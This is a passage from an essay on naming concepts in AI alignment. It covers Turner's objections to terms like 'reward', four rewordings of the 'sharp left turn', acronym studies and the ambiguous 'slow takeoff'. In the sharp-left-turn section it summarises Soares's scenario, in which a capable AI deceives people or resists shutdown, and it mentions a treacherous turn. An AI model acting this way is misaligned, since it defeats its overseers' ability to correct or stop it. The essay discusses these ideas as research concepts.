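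McDermott's replacements are an opaque name, "G0034", and a plain one, "NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER". Neither is a long description, so he gives a good reason to distrust suggestive names but not to abandon short ones.

Turner's list of suspect terms includes "agent", "optimal", "power-seeking" and "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction that some people use as an image of a language model. Most of the terms are much duller than "shoggoth". One of his main examples is "reward", the standard reinforcement learning term for the score used to adjust a system in training. The word suggests something the system wants, but Turner thinks that reward shapes an AI and that the AI probably won't try to maximize it.

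His replacements are precise but hard to read. "Optimal" could become "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations", roughly a system that further training no longer changes. It could also become a phrase about the actions that seem best given the beliefs we attribute to someone. These are different ideas, and using "optimal" for both makes them easy to confuse. His substitute for "utility", which few readers would find clearer, has 33 words and begins "internal unit of decision-making incentivization".

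Turner recommends such phrases mainly for private thinking, and says the brain can compress a long sentence into a single concept. The person then has a handle again, although one built from a description, much as the pairs in the tangram experiment built theirs. It will not help them talk to anyone who hasn't compressed the same description.

Turner believes that "word games" of this kind wasted about 3,000 hours of his time, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work, though he doesn't explain the estimate. He also makes the stronger claim that much of the case for expecting accidents with advanced AI depends on them. A commenter called Ryan agreed that many of the terms are suggestive but rejected that claim. He said the researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument about how AI could go wrong would hold just as well if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner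 disagreed because he thought that without the word "reward", it would be harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals for the AI.

Replacing a name with a neutral description is a useful way to test it. If an argument becomes less convincing after the change, part of its force came from the name. For example, a reader could replace "treacherous turn" in an argument and check whether the text still gives a reason to expect betrayal.

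Another commenter thought people should police arguments instead of language. When this commenter says "expectation", they mean an average weighted by probability, not the anticipation of a conscious mind, and they would resent having to add a caveat every time. A third commenter tries to track both what a speaker probably means by a loose term and what the commenter would mean by it. This takes so much concentration that they can barely do it when tired. As a fallback, they suggest asking the speaker for a typical example of the thing.

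One reader who broadly agreed with Turner complained that people mostly explain the sharp left turn through metaphors and cryptic sayings. The reader had seen these confusions far more often among junior people than senior researchers, which suggests that the people who coin and defend the terms may see little of the harm.

### Descriptions that direct attention to the world

In a LessWrong discussion about contentious political terms, a blogger described writing about how couples divide household tasks without using "sexism" or "emotional labor". A commenter added that another advantage of concrete descriptions is that they encourage readers to look at the world, whereas with a special term, readers engage mainly with the author and the author's concepts. Newcomers to a subject need less background to follow such descriptions, and experts may notice details they had missed. Logan defends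 "original seeing" on similar grounds.

A description of a failure nobody has observed, such as a treacherous turn, can still direct readers to things they can observe. Someone who reads that an AI might keep its skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal could look for this in a small game-playing agent, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin it had been trained to collect. But a description of what a vastly more intelligent AI would do gives readers little to observe, however concrete its wording.

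Concrete examples can also mislead. The reader who complained about cryptic sayings prefers to give examples early but finds that people mistake incidental details for the general point. People might make the same mistake with Bostrom's driverless trucks.

### The sharp left turn in four wordings

Rewriting a single scenario shows what each length can hold. A plain name for the sharp left turn might be "alignment generalization failure". A one-sentence description might be:

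> An AI becomes skilled at many tasks outside its training, but the good behaviour it learned in training does not carry over to them.

A full paragraph might be:

> Nate Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that works well in fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He argues that its skills will carry over to new fields because many kinds of training reward accurate beliefs and effective plans. Its earlier good behaviour will not carry over, because nothing pushes it as strongly towards the goals its developers intended. It may then deceive people or resist shutdown, since doing so helps it reach almost any goal. An AI this capable could threaten the whole world, and it could become this capable without redesigning itself. Soares expects the change to be quick but does not say how long it would take, and nobody had observed it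 when he wrote in 2022.

| Wording | Words | What it states | What it omits | What readers may assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sharp left turn" | 3 | Something suddenly changes direction | AI, abilities and alignment | The change happens overnight, or the AI chooses it |
| "Alignment generalization failure" | 3 | Alignment does not carry over to new situations | The AI's growing abilities | Any misbehaviour in a new situation counts |
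| Sentence | 24 | Skills carry over and good behaviour does not | The causes, speed and danger | The earlier good behaviour was reliable |
| Paragraph | 125 | The steps, the reasons for them and the danger | The comparison with evolution, and the objections | The steps are all equally well supported |

The plain name "alignment generalization failure" is too broad. It covers a chatbot that is polite in English and rude in Welsh, which nobody would call a sharp left turn. The five-word description "capabilities generalize further than alignment" fixes this by including capabilities, but it omits Soares's condition that capabilities have started to generalize very well.

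The 24-word sentence uses no technical terms, while the Alignment Forum's 34-word entry *Sharp Left Turn* includes "capabilities", "domains" and "alignment properties". But the sentence implies that the AI really had learned to behave well, whereas Soares thinks its alignment was shallow all along. Only the paragraph makes clear that the scenario is one person's prediction. Writers could fix this in the sentence by adding "Soares expects that", which is hard to add to a name.

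The paragraph contains no image or coined term, but Turner would probably still object to "reward" and "goals". Its second sentence begins "Many kinds of training reward accurate beliefs and effective plans", which is ten words. A more cautious version, "Many procedures for adjusting a neural network make accurate predictions and effective sequences of actions more likely", makes the same claim in 17. The next sentence is harder to rewrite, because the argument depends on the assumption that an AI has goals separate from its skills. A critic might well reject that assumption, but it is easy to miss because "goals" is a familiar word, so a description that avoids images and coined terms can still fail to be neutral.

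Both short names have three words, but "sharp left turn" has three syllables and "alignment generalization failure" has eleven. People who discuss the idea every day would soon want something shorter than the plain name.

### Long phrases become acronyms

One way to shorten a phrase is to use its initials, as Soares did in the post that introduced "sharp left turn", where he abbreviates "inclusive genetic fitness" to "IGF" as soon as he mentions it. Initials are opaque, so a group that starts with clear descriptions may end up with a vocabulary that newcomers can't understand.

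In *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature*, Barnett and Doubleday (2020) counted acronyms in more than 24 million titles and 18 million abstracts published in health and medical journals between 1950 and 2019. They defined an acronym as a word in which at least half the characters are capital letters, such as "DNA" or "mRNA". Acronyms in abstracts rose from 0.4 per 100 words in 1956 to 4.1 in 2019.

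Most of these acronyms never became part of a shared vocabulary. Of the 1.1 million different acronyms found, about 30% appeared only once and another 49% between two and ten times, while just over 2,000, or 0.2%, appeared more than 10,000 times. A year after their first use, only 11% had appeared in another paper in the same journal. Longer acronyms were reused less often, at 8% for those of five or more characters compared with 17% for those of two.

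These figures probably understate reuse, because the study did not cover papers' main text. An acronym that appeared fifty times in one article could count as a single use. Some acronyms may also have disappeared because nobody else studied the subject, not because the abbreviation was bad. Still, the study provides a nearly complete record of short forms, including those that failed, and the history of names for AI failures has no such record.

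Barnett and Doubleday recommend writing most phrases out in full, which is what supporters of neutral descriptions want. But they note that many journals and writing guides already recommend using few acronyms, and that many scientists seem to ignore the advice. To use only long descriptions, a community would need more discipline than most scientists have shown.

Acronyms also run out. Medical authors had used 94% of the 17,576 possible three-letter combinations. In alignment, people abbreviate "sharp left turn" to "SLT", but *SLT for AI Safety* uses the same letters for singular learning theory, a statistical theory that researchers apply to neural networks. LessWrong's page on *Singular Learning Theory* lists a question from 2023 with both "SLT" and "sharp left turn" in its title. In another discussion, a commenter added surnames to "SLT" to distinguish Soares's version of the sharp left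 turn from Pope's.

A vivid name can also be shortened to an acronym, even when there is little to gain. Barnett and Doubleday advise against acronyms that are shorter to write but have as many syllables as the full term, such as "HR" for "heart rate". "SLT" for "sharp left turn" is another example.

### Ordinary words that mislead

Plain words can cause as much confusion as images. In AI forecasting, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from modest abilities to overwhelming ones. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon (2024) describes having long assumed that a slow takeoff would take more years. But people who use the term often mean a smooth takeoff, without a sudden jump. Raemon thinks that the researcher Paul Christiano popularized the term and happened to expect both smooth progress and a longer wait.

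A made-up example shows why the two meanings can conflict. Suppose an AI starts with an ability of 1 and becomes very powerful at 128. In a smooth takeoff, its ability doubles every year, so it reaches 128 after seven years. In a sudden takeoff, its ability rises by 1 each year until a breakthrough after ten years takes it from 11 to 128 at once. The smooth, "slow" takeoff therefore produces a very powerful AI three years earlier, when the AI in the sudden takeoff has an ability of only 8.

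Raemon expects something like this because, in a smooth takeoff, AI starts helping to develop better AI sooner. Scott Alexander similarly compares graphs of "slow" and fast takeoffs in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* and finds the "slow" one higher at every point. But neither the example nor the graphs prove that a smooth takeoff must arrive first. One commenter replied to Raemon that smooth progress could take longer if the large gains came only near the end.

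"Slow" accurately describes how long the main change lasts, but not when it arrives. In the example, the smooth takeoff takes four years to go from 8 to 128, while the sudden one jumps from 11 to 128 at once. A policymaker who hears "slow takeoff" could easily conclude, wrongly, that there is plenty of time. Raemon feared this mistake in particular and offered to bet that the term would have real consequences.

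Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". "Continuous" and "discontinuous" would also be accurate, but Raemon expects people to avoid them because they have too many syllables. Another commenter suggested naming the unit of time, as in "months-long takeoff" or "years-long takeoff". These names are short and plain, and they include an estimate that can be checked. They would also have answered the question, which people kept asking, of how fast a foom has to be.

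Long neutral descriptions are slow, and the ordinary words in them can also be misunderstood. LessWrong's tag page *Terminology / Jargon (meta)* lists a 2026 post on confusion around "reward hacking" and an older one called '"Zero Sum" is a misnomer'.

Biologists have had similar trouble with protein names, which shows that a plain name can be as hard to replace as a vivid one. *The case of Connective Tissue Growth Factor (CTGF)* describes a family of proteins whose discoverers gave them different acronyms, some of them misleading or inaccurate. Searching a medical database for one acronym, "NOV", returns more than 3.6 million results because it also matches words such as "novel" and "November". When scientists proposed uniform names based on the order of discovery, several groups kept the old ones for years, and some campaigned against renaming CTGF.

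### Between a vivid name and a paragraph

One compromise is to keep a name like "sharp left turn" but always define it where it first appears, rather than replace it with a 125-word description. This satisfies Askell's demand for a plain-English definition and makes the term easier for newcomers to understand. It also reduces false precision, because an author who writes a definition has to choose one meaning. Byrnes and the reader who pictured something overnight might have needed fewer comments if each had begun with a 24-word definition.

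A definition does little to prevent undue ownership or undue credibility, since the name still belongs to someone and still makes the idea seem established. Later writers may also omit even a careful definition, because people who have learned a term tend to drop the explanation, as the students in the tangram experiment did.

A plain short name, which Askell prefers, gives outsiders roughly the right idea and is less likely to make them feel excluded. It also weakens the claim to ownership, because nobody seems to own a phrase like "emotionally charged debating". But a plain name can still sound more precise than it is, as "slow takeoff" does. An author could easily test for this by asking ten people outside the field what they think the name means. For "slow takeoff", asking which kind of takeoff comes first would have been enough.

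The blogger Malcolm Ocean defends the opposite approach, and one of his favourite examples is Kahneman's use of "System 1" and "System 2" for fast and slow thinking. Ocean thinks that if Kahneman had called them "emotional cognition" and "rational cognition", experts would have been unaffected. But people who half remembered the theory would have recalled only the contrast between emotion and reason, and newcomers would have wrongly thought they already understood it. With an opaque name, newcomers know that they have missed something.

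Ocean compares this to overshadowing, in which describing a scene in words makes eyewitnesses misremember its details. He suggests keeping toys nearby during long conversations and assigning one to each new concept, so that two people could later refer to "the pink sparkly ball thing". He is not sure that opaque names are always a good idea, and asks readers where they work.

Several readers had doubts. One compared "System 1" to a programmer calling a new type of data "Object1", and preferred new words made from shortened old ones. Another worried that numbered names would become annoying if people used them for everything. A third thought that a private vocabulary makes a group look like a cult and makes its ideas harder to criticize. Somebody quoted a comment that partly blamed Drexler's difficulties on the words he coined while arguing for nanotechnology, such as "eutactic".

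But another reader gave an example in Ocean's favour. "Superrationality", a term from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, sounds like a very strong form of ordinary rationality, though the reader said it means something quite different. Someone who guesses the meaning may argue for a long time before noticing the mistake, whereas they would probably have asked what "System 3" meant.

Alignment researchers already have some nearly opaque names, such as DeepMind's "Christiano2" and, for many newcomers, "foom". Newcomers did ask what "foom" meant, as Ocean would predict, but people who know the word still disagree about its meaning. An opaque name can stop newcomers from assuming they understand it, but experts can still come to use it in different senses.

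The table gives a rough judgement of how well each option avoids Askell's costs.

| Cost | Long description | Name with definition | Plain short name | Opaque name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier to entry | Avoids it | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Alienation | Avoids it | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Harder discussion between groups | Avoids it | Mostly | Partly | No |
| False precision | Partly | Mostly, if the definition is precise | No | Partly |
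| Undue ownership | Avoids it | No | Mostly | No |
| Undue credibility | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly |

The long description does best against Askell's list because the list contains only the drawbacks of terms, not their benefits. The options can also be combined. The plain name "alignment generalization failure" does not rule out the rude Welsh chatbot by itself. Adding the one-sentence description would rule it out, but would not make the name easier to say.
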